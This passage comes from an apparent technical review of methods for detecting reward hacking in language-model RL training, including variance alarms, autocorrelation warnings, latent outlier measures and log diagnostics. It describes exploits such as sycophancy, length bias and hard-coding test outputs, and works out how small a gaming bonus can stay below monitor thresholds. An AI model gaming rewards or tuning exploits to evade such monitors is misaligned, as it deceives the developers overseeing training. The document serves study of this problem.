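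There is some evidence that averages hide gaming in actual training runs, but it is weaker than it first appears. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) analysed training runs of small models, about the size of GPT-2, and compared responses to the same prompts at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Abahana counted a comparison as reward hacking if the reward model's score rose while a Claude judge's mark out of ten fell. In 3 of 12 training settings, the averages over all prompts showed no hacking but some individual prompts did. The most aggressive setting had the highest rate, at 37 of 256 comparisons. In that setting, however, both scores rose in 26 comparisons, both fell in 27, and the reward fell while the judge's mark rose in 30. If the two scores were unrelated and noisy, each of these four outcomes would occur about 30 times, so most of the 37 could be due to chance.

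Abahana also fitted a model to predict hacking from measurements taken before each transition. The model ranked a random hacked comparison above a random clean one 82% of the time and caught 79% of the hacked ones, but five out of six of its alarms were false. Its inputs included the judges' marks, so it did not rely on rewards alone. Regression to the mean could also explain some of its success. If a response happens to get a low reward and a high mark, the next response to the same prompt will tend to get a higher reward and a lower mark, which Abahana counts as hacking.

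### Variance and two peaks

The monitoring package rlwatch applies this idea through fixed rules. *Reward hacking proxy*, the documentation page for its main detector, argues that some rollouts exploit a flaw before others do, which makes the reward variance jump or splits the rewards into a normal cluster and a hacked one. The detector ignores the first 50 steps, measures the variance over the next 20, and keeps the result as a fixed baseline. It issues a warning when the variance at any later step exceeds three times the baseline, and a critical alarm at six times. The baseline needs to be fixed because a rolling one would rise as gradual hacking increased the variance.

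These rules would work well on the worked example's trigger, which added a bonus of five times the standard deviation of the ordinary score. The warning would come when about 9% of outputs used the trigger and the critical alarm at about 28%, well before nearly every output used it.

Smaller bonuses are a different matter. If a trigger adds a bonus $B$ to a share $p$ of outputs, it adds $B^2p(1-p)$ to the variance, which is at most $B^2/4$. For the total to exceed three times the ordinary variance $\sigma^2$, we need

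$$\frac{B^2}{4} > 2\sigma^2, \quad \text{or} \quad B > 2.83\,\sigma.$$

The critical alarm requires $B > 4.47\,\sigma$. Suppose rubric totals run from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. An exploit must then be worth more than 0.57, over half of the available marks, to trigger even the warning. A policy could learn to fake a criterion worth 30% of the marks in every output without the variance ever exceeding 1.6 times its baseline.

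A developer could lower the multiplier, at the risk of more false alarms. With eight rollouts per step and normally distributed rewards, sampling noise alone pushes the variance above three times a correct baseline in about 4 of every 1,000 steps, and above 1.5 times the baseline in about 160. With 256 rollouts per step, noise would almost never push the variance above even 1.5 times the baseline, so a lower multiplier would be practical for large runs.

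Honest learning also changes the variance, and a larger batch cannot fix that. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a model that passes 5% of the time has a reward variance of 0.0475. If it improves honestly until it passes just over 17% of the time, the variance triples and the warning fires. The documentation therefore recommends a higher multiplier for sparse pass-or-fail rewards.

The second rule checks for two clusters. rlwatch collects up to 200 individual rewards and applies Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far their distribution lies from the closest distribution with a single peak. It issues a warning if the p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a single-peaked distribution would seldom produce so large a discrepancy. This test can in principle detect exploits that the variance rule misses. When half the outputs use a trigger and ordinary scores are normally distributed, a second peak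 appears once the bonus exceeds $2\sigma$, whereas the variance warning requires a bonus of $2.83\,\sigma$. But two peaks that barely separate are hard to recognise in 200 samples, and by then half the outputs already use the trigger. The test also makes little sense for pass-or-fail rewards, which form two clusters from the start.

Neither rule detects slow gaming that raises all scores together, so the package has a separate detector for the mean. According to *Reward mean drift*, it warns when the mean reward has moved in the same direction for 50 consecutive steps and by more than 0.1 in total. It has no critical level because a well-designed reward should also rise steadily while a model learns. The advice to users is to read the model's outputs and judge for themselves.

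The requirement of 50 consecutive steps is very strict if the detector receives raw averages. With 256 rollouts per step and a standard deviation of 0.2, noise changes the mean by about 0.018 between steps. If a policy gains 0.002 per step, enough to reach the 0.1 threshold in 50 steps, its mean will still fall on nearly half of them. For an even chance of 50 rises in a row, the mean would have to climb by about 0.04 per step, or 2 in total, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1. Averaging the mean over the previous 50 steps before passing it to the detector would solve this but would delay detection somewhat. Neither documentation page reports how often its rule detects gaming in runs with a known onset.

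### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

These alarms work only when some outputs are already gaming the reward. The theory of critical slowing down could give an earlier warning. It applies to systems that stay in a stable state while conditions slowly change, until that state disappears and the system moves abruptly to another. As that point approaches, the system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances.

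The simplest example is a quantity $x$ that changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \mu - x^2,$$

where $\mu$ stands for outside conditions. For positive $\mu$ there is a stable state at $x = \sqrt{\mu}$. If something pushes $x$ a small distance $\varepsilon$ away from it, then $\varepsilon$ shrinks at the rate $2\sqrt{\mu}\,\varepsilon$. At $\mu = 1$ the disturbance fades at a rate of 2, and at $\mu = 0.01$ at a rate of only 0.2. At $\mu = 0$ recovery stops, and below zero there is no stable state left, so $x$ falls without limit.

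Few people can push a system and time its recovery, but random disturbances do the same job. If we measure the system at regular intervals, its distance from the stable state follows

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varphi\,\varepsilon_t + \eta_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is fresh noise with variance $\sigma_\eta^2$ and $\varphi$ is the fraction of a disturbance that survives to the next measurement. The correlation between successive measurements, called the lag-one autocorrelation or AR(1) coefficient, equals $\varphi$. The variance settles at $\sigma_\eta^2/(1-\varphi^2)$. Both rise as recovery slows.

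| Autocorrelation $\varphi$ | Measurements for a disturbance to halve | Variance, as a multiple of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

This is the variance of a single quantity over time, such as the mean reward from step to step, whereas rlwatch monitors the spread across rollouts within one step. The two can change independently, so a run's mean reward could swing more and more widely while the spread within each batch stays the same.

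The theory has experimental support in ecology. In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the shift was complete, but the food web was already reorganising when they appeared. That year is therefore not a lead time before onset, as the term is used for training runs.

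### Chauhan's application to reward hacking

*Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming* (Chauhan, 2025), a research report on a personal website, applies this theory to language models. It cites Scheffer and colleagues (2009) for the theory's standing in ecology and climate science. The report compares four ways of rewarding a model for solving problems. Outcome supervision rewards the final answer, process supervision rewards the individual reasoning steps, a hybrid combines the two, and an adaptive scheme relies more on process rewards for harder problems.

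For each method and each of five difficulty levels, Chauhan tracked the hacking rate, removed its trend, and computed the autocorrelation of the residuals in a sliding window. An alarm went off when the autocorrelation exceeded 0.7. No hacking began at the two easiest levels within 10,000 steps. The table gives the onset steps for the other three levels and the alarm's performance.

| Supervision | Onset, level 3 | Onset, level 4 | Onset, level 5 | Recall | Precision | Lead time (steps) |
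|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 2,200 | 1,500 | 1,100 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 700 |
| Process | none | none | 8,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2,600 |
| Hybrid | 4,500 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,833 |
| Adaptive | 5,000 | none | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2,800 |

Recall is the share of onsets that had a warning, and precision is the share of warnings that came before an onset. The alarm caught six of eight onsets, with lead times of 700 to 2,800 steps, and stayed silent in the twelve cases without hacking. Its recall was therefore 0.75 and its precision 1.00. That precision with those lead times would be an excellent result, but eight onsets is a small sample. If all twenty cases were independent, the counts would be compatible with a true precision as low as 61% and a false-alarm rate as high as 22% (95% bounds).

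The alarm caught the onset of hacking at level 4 but missed it at levels 3 and 5. The misses included the hardest problems, where a warning mattered most because the hacking rate reached 50.6% under outcome supervision, compared with 1.5% under the adaptive scheme. Too little data before an early onset might explain the miss at level 5, but level 3 had 700 more steps of history than level 4.

A more basic difficulty is that the method uses the autocorrelation of the hacking rate, so someone must already be able to label hacks. A developer who can do that could set an alarm for when the hacking rate passes, say, 2%, and Chauhan doesn't compare the method with such an alarm. Needing labels also removes the main attraction of monitoring the spread of rewards, which is that it requires only the rewards. A developer could compute the autocorrelation of the mean reward instead, but Chauhan reports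 no results for that.

It is also unclear whether the 10,000-step runs took place. Chauhan describes one 50-step run, with a single random seed, as real training, and gives computing times for a separate set of 24 runs of 3,000 steps each. Chauhan doesn't explain how the 10,000-step series was produced, and there appears to be no published code or paper that does. If it came from a simulation designed to have a tipping point, the alarm's success would show only that it can detect one in such a system.

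The results of the 24 shorter runs are hard to reconcile with the onset table. In the shorter runs, true accuracy began to fall after about 1,500 to 1,667 steps under all eight types of supervision, and Chauhan concludes that the timing depends on training dynamics and model capacity, not on the supervision. In the onset table, changing the method of supervision delays onset on the hardest problems from step 1,100 to step 8,000 or prevents it altogether.

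In the 50-step run, rewards had a variance of 0.1770 under outcome supervision and 0.0018 under process supervision. Chauhan argues that this 98-fold difference makes the outcome signal so noisy that training finds shortcuts instead of valid reasoning. But variance depends on the scale of the reward. A pass-or-fail reward has a variance of 0.177 whenever 23% of answers pass, with or without shortcuts, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes most of a difference in scale. Low variance also did not bring good results in the 24 runs. Process supervision ended with 21.7% accuracy and outcome supervision with 56.7%, and Chauhan attributes the poor result to a mismatched verifier.

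Even with real data, the 0.7 threshold would need more justification. Autocorrelation depends on the interval between measurements. The same rate of recovery gives an autocorrelation of 0.7 for measurements 100 steps apart and 0.96 for measurements ten steps apart. Estimates from short windows are also rough, with a standard error of about 0.19 for a window of 20 measurements when the true value is 0.5. A sliding window produces many such estimates over a long run, and some may cross 0.7 by chance.

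Sampling noise in the hacking rate has the opposite effect and hides a real signal. Suppose the true rate fluctuates around 5% with a standard deviation of one percentage point and an autocorrelation of 0.9. If the developer checks 100 outputs at each measurement, sampling adds random errors of about 2.2 points, and the measured autocorrelation drops to about 0.16. To measure an autocorrelation of 0.7, the developer would have to label about 1,700 outputs each time.

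### Missed transitions and false alarms

Some abrupt changes may give no warning. Truong and Truong (2025), in *Entropy Collapse*, argue that this is true of a large class of systems that reinforce their own most common outputs. In their model, a system chooses among $N$ options. At each step it raises every option's probability to a power $\alpha$, rescales the results, and mixes in a fraction $\beta$ of random choice. The system spreads its choices evenly when $\alpha$ is small but collapses onto a few options once $\alpha$ passes $1/(1-\beta)$. With 50 options and $\beta = 0.003$, it loses about 70% of its diversity, measured as entropy, in a single jump, which physicists call a first-order transition. Truong and Truong say that variance and autocorrelation give no warning because they stay finite up to the threshold. They accept that critical slowing down does occur before tipping points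 like the one in the $\mu - x^2$ example.

Their own proof, however, shows that a jump in the outcome is compatible with slowing beforehand. A small departure from the even spread is multiplied by $(1-\beta)\alpha$ at each step. This factor is the $\varphi$ of the autocorrelation formula, and it reaches 1 exactly at the threshold. At $\alpha = 0.5$, half of a disturbance survives each step, and at $\alpha = 0.99$ almost 99% does, which would make the variance of small fluctuations about 29 times larger.

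The objection still holds in a narrower form. Truong and Truong also find that a collapsed system stays collapsed when $\alpha$ falls back, so both the collapsed and uncollapsed states can be stable near the threshold. One large disturbance could then cause a collapse before recovery had slowed much. Truong and Truong study models trained on their own outputs and do not directly address reward hacking, but a policy that suddenly finds a high-reward exploit could behave similarly.

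Slowing might also fail to appear before gaming because the theory assumes a system at rest in a stable state, and a policy in training may have no such state. In the trigger example, the trigger's log-odds rose from the first step, so no earlier state lost its stability and the policy had no state to recover to.

The equation from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for the share of accepted answers that are wrong does allow a case where the theory applies. When that share is very small, it changes at a proportional rate of $p(1-p)A$, where $p$ is the share of answers the checker accepts and $A$ is positive if learning to give right answers also favours wrong accepted answers over right ones. While $A$ is negative, a chance increase in wrong accepted answers fades. If training slowly pushes $A$ towards zero, these increases take longer to fade, and autocorrelation should rise before gaming starts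 to grow.

The same equation shows how a false alarm could arise. If a policy improves honestly from 50% to 95% accepted answers, $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 to 0.0475. Disturbances last about five times as long, even though $A$ hasn't changed and the policy isn't about to start gaming the reward. Lowering the learning rate, as many training schedules do, has a similar effect. If each update removes 40% of a disturbance, the autocorrelation between steps is 0.6. Halving the learning rate reduces the share removed to 20%, which raises the autocorrelation to 0.8 and would set off Chauhan's alarm.

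In ecology, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) found in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* that common warning indicators can have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions, and that their performance varies between data sets. An indicator based on an explicit model of the system did better. For a training run, this would mean fitting a model of how the reward normally fluctuates, including the effects of the learning-rate schedule, and raising an alarm only when the data depart from it.

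### Outliers in a reward model's latent space

Before a reward model scores a response, it represents the response as a long list of numbers called a latent vector. Two responses with the same score can have very different vectors. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for reward hacking in the spread of these vectors. Their method works with an ordinary graded reward learned from human preferences.

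It requires a special reward model, InfoRM. Training an ordinary reward model only encourages it to predict which of two responses people prefer, so its vectors can also carry irrelevant details such as length. InfoRM's training adds a penalty for information in the vector $S$ that the preference $Y$ doesn't call for, with the objective

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y),$$

where $X$ is the text and $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The result is a compact vector of 128 or 256 numbers.

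To measure gaming, Miao and colleagues collect vectors for responses from the starting policy and calculate their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For the vector $s_i$ of each new response, they compute the squared Mahalanobis distance

$$d_i^2 = (s_i - \mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s_i - \mu),$$

which measures distance relative to the usual variation in each direction. Suppose vectors have only two numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response that differs from the mean by 0.5 in the first number has a squared distance of 0.25, which is unremarkable. If it differs by 0.5 in the second number instead, the squared distance is 25.

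If the starting vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution, $d_i^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the vector has numbers. This gives a probability $p_i$ of seeing a distance at least that large by chance. In the two-number example, the probabilities are 0.88 and about 0.000004. The Mahalanobis Outlier Proportion, or MOP, is the share of responses for which this probability is below a threshold $\alpha$, such as 0.01:

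$$\text{MOP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(p_i < \alpha).$$

Responses from the starting policy should give a MOP of about 1%. A higher value means more of the new responses are unlike those the starting policy usually wrote.

Miao and colleagues tested the measure on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 data sets. They asked GPT-4 to label responses as hacked if they were severely repetitive, overcautious or off topic. The hacked responses consistently lay far from the starting distribution, while normal responses from the trained policy stayed close to it. This is better evidence than a rise in variance alone, because it compares hacking with ordinary learning in the same runs. Straight-line distance separated the two groups much less well. When an ordinary reward model supplied the reward, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Using MOP to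 help decide when to stop a run gave better results on two data sets than training with a KL penalty.

The method takes more work than monitoring the variance of rewards. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in an ordinary reward model's vectors did not reliably indicate gaming, so a developer who already has such a model must also train InfoRM and run it on the policy's responses. This comes close to comparing two reward models. Miao and colleagues also do not report a lead time. They note that MOP rises when outliers appear, which is true by construction because MOP counts outliers.

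The labels also favour conspicuous failures. Repetition, needless refusals and irrelevant text are easy to recognise with GPT-4 and probably stand out in InfoRM too. Gradual gaming, such as a slightly more confident tone, was not on the list and could be much harder to detect with this measure. If every response shifted by three standard deviations along one direction of a 128-number vector, the typical response would be more extreme in that direction than almost anything the starting policy wrote. Yet under a chi-squared test on the whole vector, MOP would rise only from 1% to about 4%, because ordinary variation in the other 127 directions would obscure the shift. Miao and colleagues transform the vectors before testing them, which could change this figure. A developer who already suspects a particular trait would do better to test that direction alone, where the same shift would flag about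 two-thirds of responses.

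## The case that reward statistics cannot tell gaming from improvement

The variance alarms, cluster tests and autocorrelation measures described so far work only if gaming affects reward statistics differently from honest learning, which is not guaranteed. They use only the proxy reward $r = t + u$, and any change in it could come from either true quality $t$ or the unearned bonus $u$.

### Two runs with the same rewards

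Suppose two training runs each produce four essays at every check, and the judge gives the same marks in both. The essays in run A deserve their marks, but those in run B get steadily worse while the bonus grows.

| Step | Proxy marks, both runs | Mean | Variance | True marks, run A | Mean | True marks, run B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.5 | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5.0 |
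| 100 | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 0.5 | 5, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 5, 7, 7, 9 | 7 | 2.0 | 5, 7, 7, 9 | 7 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 |
| 300 | 7, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | 0.5 | 7, 8, 8, 9 | 8 | 3, 4, 3, 4 | 3.5 |

At step 200 the variance is four times its starting value, which triggers a warning under rlwatch's rule. The warning is correct in run B and false in run A. No statistic computed from the proxy marks could distinguish the two runs, because their marks are the same at every step.

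The same construction works for any gamed run in which each rollout earns $r = t + u$, where $t$ is its true quality and $u$ is the bonus from gaming. An honest run in which each rollout has true quality $t' = t + u$ and no bonus would produce exactly the same rewards. The mean, variance, skewness, number of peaks and autocorrelation of the rewards would therefore also be the same. If a detector that sees only rewards raises an alarm on the gamed run with probability 0.9, it also raises one on the honest run with probability 0.9. For any such detector, the miss rate on the gamed run and the false-alarm rate on the honest run add up to one, as they do for a detector that raises alarms at random.

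Single outputs can tie in the same way. Wang and colleagues describe a proxy as a compression of many qualities into one score, so very different behaviours can get the same score. In their example, a flawed judge gives equal marks to a valid proof and a fabricated argument.

Even the usual sign of gaming, a rising proxy with falling true performance, can't be detected without measuring true performance separately. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that this sign misses some cases, since an exploit can be present from the start or can raise the proxy without lowering quality. An exploit that was already universal at step 0 would cause no change in the rewards.

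### What would break the tie

To separate run A from run B, a developer has to know something about true quality or the bonus beyond what the rewards show. Several kinds of knowledge would do:

- A ceiling on true quality. If a fifth of the questions in an exam have no correct answer, an honest model can pass at most 80%. A pass rate of 90% must then include at least 10 points of unearned reward.
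- A limit on how fast quality can rise. If a model of this size has never gained more than half a mark in 100 steps, a gain of two marks is suspicious.
- A known shape for honest rewards. The cluster test relies on this.
- A record of earlier runs in which somebody measured true quality. If the variance tripled in 30% of the gamed runs and 3% of the honest ones, a tripling multiplies the odds of gaming by ten.

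Assuming that quality and error are independent isn't enough to tell gaming from improvement using the distribution of their sum, the proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues study what happens when a developer keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If quality and error are independent and error has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings no gain in average quality, because the outputs that pass have enormous errors. If the two distributions are swapped, so that quality has the heavier tail, the proxy reward has exactly the same distribution, but almost all of the extra reward in the outputs that pass is real quality. To distinguish these cases, a developer would have to know whether quality or error has the heavier tail.

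A light-tailed proxy reward does not prove that its errors are light-tailed, either. Kwa and colleagues treat it as strong evidence, but they note that quality and error could both be heavy-tailed and still have a light-tailed sum if large errors nearly always offset extreme quality. They consider this unlikely in practice, which is reasonable, but the rewards could not confirm that judgement.

The argument proves that for every gamed run, an honest run could produce the same rewards, but not that such honest runs are common. If models rarely improve in the way run A did, run A's rewards are good evidence of gaming, though not proof. How much the argument matters in practice therefore depends on what rewards honest and gamed runs actually produce.

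### What a reward model's activations retain

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares genuine and exploitative responses in three settings. The exploits were sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), excessive length, and code gaming, such as hard-coding the outputs the tests expect. In every setting, both kinds of response appeared among those with a proxy reward above 0.85, a region the paper calls the "reward-blind zone". The paper also estimates what share of all the policy's outputs moved into the high-reward, exploitative region during training.

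| Setting | Genuine responses above 0.85 | Exploitative responses above 0.85 | Share of all outputs that became exploitative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 32 | 74 | 26% |
| Length bias | 10 | 109 | 40% |
| Code gaming | 2 | 303 | 42% |

There seems to be hardly any overlap for code gaming, where only two genuine responses scored above 0.85, although Beigi and colleagues say that the overlap is most extreme there. A developer who read the highest-scoring programs would have found almost nothing but exploits, so high reward was itself a reason for suspicion. It would be a much weaker reason if the model had learned to solve the problems, because many genuine programs would then score above 0.85 too.

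The growing shares show that exploitation spread through part of the outputs rather than shifting all of them together, as advocates of variance monitoring expect. The effect on variance could still be small. If exploitative outputs scored one standard deviation higher than the rest, shares of 26% to 42% would raise the variance by only 19% to 24%. In code gaming, the proxy reward also accelerated sharply once the model discovered the exploit, which a reward monitor could have detected. But honest progress can accelerate too, as when one agent in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* jumped from 28% to 59% without gaming anything.

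Beigi and colleagues trained a small neural network, the Auditor, to separate the two kinds of response. Like the InfoRM outlier measure, it uses the reward model's internal activations instead of its score. The genuine examples it learned from are responses that people preferred in the original comparison data. The exploitative ones come from a second language model, the Hacker, which they trained to earn a high proxy reward while avoiding detection by the Auditor.

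Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good, so Beigi and colleagues need a way to filter them out. For each prompt they have a response that people preferred and one that people rejected. They compute

$$S = (1 - C)\,G,$$

where $G$ is the margin by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected scores. $C$ compares directions in the space of activations. It is 1 if the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does, and 0 if the two directions are unrelated. Suppose the rejected response scores 0.5, the preferred one 0.7 and the Hacker's 0.9, so that $G = 1$. If $C = 0.9$, then $S$ is 0.1 and the response looks like more of what people wanted. If $C = 0.2$, then $S$ is 0.8 and the response has found some other way to score well.

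Beigi and colleagues then tested the Auditor on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with proxy rewards above 0.85. The mean reward was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploitative ones. They selected the responses to produce this near-tie, so it can't be used to estimate how often ties occur. Other measurements could still separate the groups. GPT-4, judging the text alone, gave the genuine responses a mean score of 0.78 and the exploitative ones 0.34, while the Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21.

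The Auditor's result is less secure than it appears from these figures. The genuine responses came from the comparison data and the exploitative ones from the Hacker, so the Auditor may have partly learned to recognise who wrote a response. Beigi and colleagues drew both sets of prompts from the same distribution, but this doesn't remove differences between the writers.

They also say that the two kinds of response separate clearly along the preference direction, yet a detector that used only this direction ranked a genuine response above an exploitative one 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. The full Auditor did so 82% of the time. On a test set built so that exploits lay along the preference direction and genuine responses did not, the Auditor scored 79%, so its accuracy didn't depend on that direction alone. Elsewhere they report that it misclassified 4% to 9% of each kind of response.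 Errors that low would imply a ranking accuracy of at least 85%, so the two sets of figures must come from different test data.

Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss exploits that follow the preference direction or arise from faults in the preference data. This is its most important limitation for detecting gradual gaming. If the people who compared responses favoured a confident tone, a policy that grows steadily more confident is moving in the direction they chose, so the Auditor is unlikely to flag it.

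### A test with exact probabilities

Besides rewards, training logs contain the probability that the policy gave to each action. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, investigates whether these probabilities can reveal gaming. In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a secret word. A green tile marks a correct letter in the right place, and a yellow tile marks a correct letter in the wrong place. The post describes a model with half a billion parameters that was trained to play with a fixed list of 156 words, which made it possible to calculate the exact probability of every guess.

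The main proxy was a flawed score, averaged over guesses, that gave more credit for yellow tiles than for green ones. It still looked reasonable before training, because a competent player scored 1.72 times as high as a random one and the scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the true reward. The true reward was graded, giving more credit for solving the word in fewer guesses and none for failing. A policy was certified as a hacker if its proxy score was higher and its true reward lower than those of the starting model that all policies shared.

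Seven attempts to train a reward-hacking model with GRPO failed. Most of them made the model a better player, because farming yellow tiles earned only about 0.03 or 0.04 more than playing well. Switching the reward from the average of the scores to their sum favored longer games and raised the advantage of farming to about 1.2. The policy began to drag out its games, averaging six guesses by about the 80th training group, but it was back to 3.75 by the 100th. Removing the KL penalty did not produce lasting hacking either.

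The model was therefore fine-tuned on the moves of a script that farmed yellow tiles. The subtlest resulting policy farmed for about four and a half turns and then tried to solve the word. It solved 64.5% of games, up from 53.0% for the starting model, but graded truth fell from 0.245 to 0.207 because it took longer. A developer who tracked only the share of games solved would have promoted this policy. A binary measure of true performance can therefore miss gaming that a graded one reveals.

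The drop of 0.038 could be due to chance, since a rough calculation from the solve rates gives a standard error of about 0.02 to 0.025 for a sample of 200 games. An earlier policy had shown a larger drop of 0.051, which disappeared after the training was repeated and the evaluation improved. There is also some evidence that the effect is real. Farming for four turns left graded truth unchanged and farming for five lowered it by 0.119, so one would expect a small decline in between.

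#### Effective sample size

The author recorded 2,000 games played by a competent reference policy, which chose a random word 15% of the time. The question was whether these logs could show that a new policy was a hacker without letting it play. A standard technique reweights each logged game by how much likelier the new policy would have been to play it. If $w_i$ is the weight of game $i$, the effective sample size is

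$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With four games of equal weight, the ESS is 4. If one game has all the weight, the ESS is 1, because the other three provide no information about the new policy. The author divides the ESS by the number of games, so a ratio of 1 means that every logged game counts equally and a ratio near 0 means that almost none count. Before seeing the results, the author decided not to trust estimates for which this ratio was below 0.05.

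The paper also measures how often each new policy picked words that the reference policy would choose only through random exploration, about one time in a thousand.

| Policy | Proxy score | Graded truth | ESS | Rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign drift | level | level | 0.64 | 5% |
| Benign improver | up | up | 0.03 | 1% |
| Degraded player | down | down | 0.12 | 12% |
| Farmed for four turns | up | level | 0.00 | 12% |
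| Hacker, solves more games | up | down | 0.00 | 15% |
| Hacker, mild training | up | down | 0.00 | 16% |
| Hacker, heavy training | up | down | 0.00 | 15% |

ESS collapsed for every certified hacker tested, but it also fell below the threshold for the benign improver, whose graded truth had more than doubled. It stayed above the threshold for the degraded player. A low ESS therefore did not distinguish hacking from improvement, because ESS measured how far a policy had moved from the reference policy, and a policy can also move far by improving.

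A fairer comparison used a benign policy about as far from the reference as the subtle hacker was, measured by the variance of the weights. The drifted policy was a close match when sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which made it less random, and it then played better than the reference. The logs were divided into 20 subsets, and six diagnostics were computed on each: ESS, the entropy of the weights, the share of weight in the top 1% of games, the largest weight, the variance, and the estimated proxy score.

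ESS separated the two policies perfectly, with lower values for the hacker, because the logs contained very few games of the kind the hacker plays. If the weights have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the ESS as a share of the games equals $m^2/(m^2+s^2)$. When two policies have similar variances, the one with the lower ESS must therefore have the lower mean weight. The weights should average about 1 when the logs cover a policy's games well, so the hacker's lower mean points to poor coverage. An honest player with unusual tastes could produce the same pattern, so the separation doesn't show that ESS detected gaming.

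The author had therefore set a stricter test in advance. To count as specific to hacking, a diagnostic's correlation with the gap between estimated proxy and true scores had to be at least 0.15 stronger than its correlation with the variance of the weights. None of the six diagnostics passed. ESS came closest, with a correlation with the gap of 0.44 when it needed 0.50.

The figure of 0 out of 6 overstates how decisive the experiment was. Only four diagnostics could pass, because the rule required impossible correlations of 1.15 for the variance and 1.07 for the largest weight. With 20 subsets, a correlation of 0.44 has a standard error of nearly 0.2, which is too imprecise to distinguish it from 0.50. The author also points out that the estimated gap depends on the same unstable weights as the diagnostics. The experiment found no diagnostic specific to gaming, but it was too small to show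 that none exists.

The study's other limits are also severe. It used one small model, one reference policy and a single random seed for the log analysis. Every hacker exploited the same proxy and learned from a script. A policy that discovers an exploit gradually through reinforcement learning might stay closer to its old behaviour, which would make it harder to detect by its distance from that behaviour but easier to evaluate from the logs.

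### KL divergence has no direction

KL divergence shares this weakness with ESS. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time. The divergence from this starting policy is 0.37 whether training makes the model right 90% of the time or wrong 90% of the time.

A large KL divergence can come from changes unrelated to the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes that some changes to a policy increase KL divergence without raising either the proxy or the gold reward, while very small but targeted changes can alter its behaviour considerably. Wang and colleagues make the second point about reward hacking, giving a sycophantic tone as an example of an exploit that adds little divergence. If a stock phrase appeared in a fifth of the original responses and now appears in all of them, it adds only log 5, or 1.6, if nothing else changes. Harmless changes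 in wording that add 0.01 at each of 500 tokens add 5 in total.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that researchers monitor KL divergence closely during training because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. KL divergence measures how far a model has moved but not in which direction, which is enough for this purpose because a broken model needs attention either way.

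### Early signals of collapse

Some practitioners argue that reward is the wrong curve to watch because it changes late. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes four attempts to train a search agent with several reward components. About fifteen training steps before the reward fell, the number of search-and-read steps per episode became erratic and rose. Verma suggests saving a checkpoint and intervening when this number exceeds 1.5 times its baseline, and calls the multiplier a rule of thumb. The evidence is weaker than four runs would suggest because one ran out of memory and another learned nothing.

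This finding concerns training collapse, in which the reward eventually falls and confirms the earlier warning. But when a policy games its reward, the reward keeps rising, so waiting longer never shows whether a warning was right.

Signals of collapse are also not specific enough on their own. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* examined entropy, which measures how varied a policy's choices are and usually drops before a collapse. But entropy also fell to 0.095 in a run that was succeeding, and to 0.04 just before the jump from 28% to 59%. A reliable warning also required that the agent's prediction reward had saturated and its response length had become stuck. The combined alarm fired 73, 53 and 13 steps before three collapses that were not used to set its thresholds.

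*Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on training research agents, similarly combines entropy with reward. It treats a sustained fall in entropy as a collapse only if the reward has also stopped rising, because entropy falls during healthy learning too. Training then resumes from the last checkpoint before the collapse, with a lower learning rate and more encouragement to explore. The collapse rule would not detect gaming, because a policy that has settled on a high-reward exploit has falling entropy and rising reward, just as in successful learning.

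### What an unspecific alarm can still do

Defenders of reward monitoring can accept all of this and reply that an alarm could still help people choose which checkpoints to re-grade, even if it can't identify gaming. A panel of careful examiners might be able to re-grade a few dozen checkpoints but not all of them.

Suppose a run has 100 checkpoints, 10 of which show gaming, and an alarm fires on 60% of those 10 and 20% of the rest. It flags 24 checkpoints, and the examiners find gaming in 6 of them. If they had picked 24 at random, they would have found 2.4 on average. Three out of four alarms are false, which is tolerable when an alarm only prompts an inspection but would not be if it stopped the run automatically.

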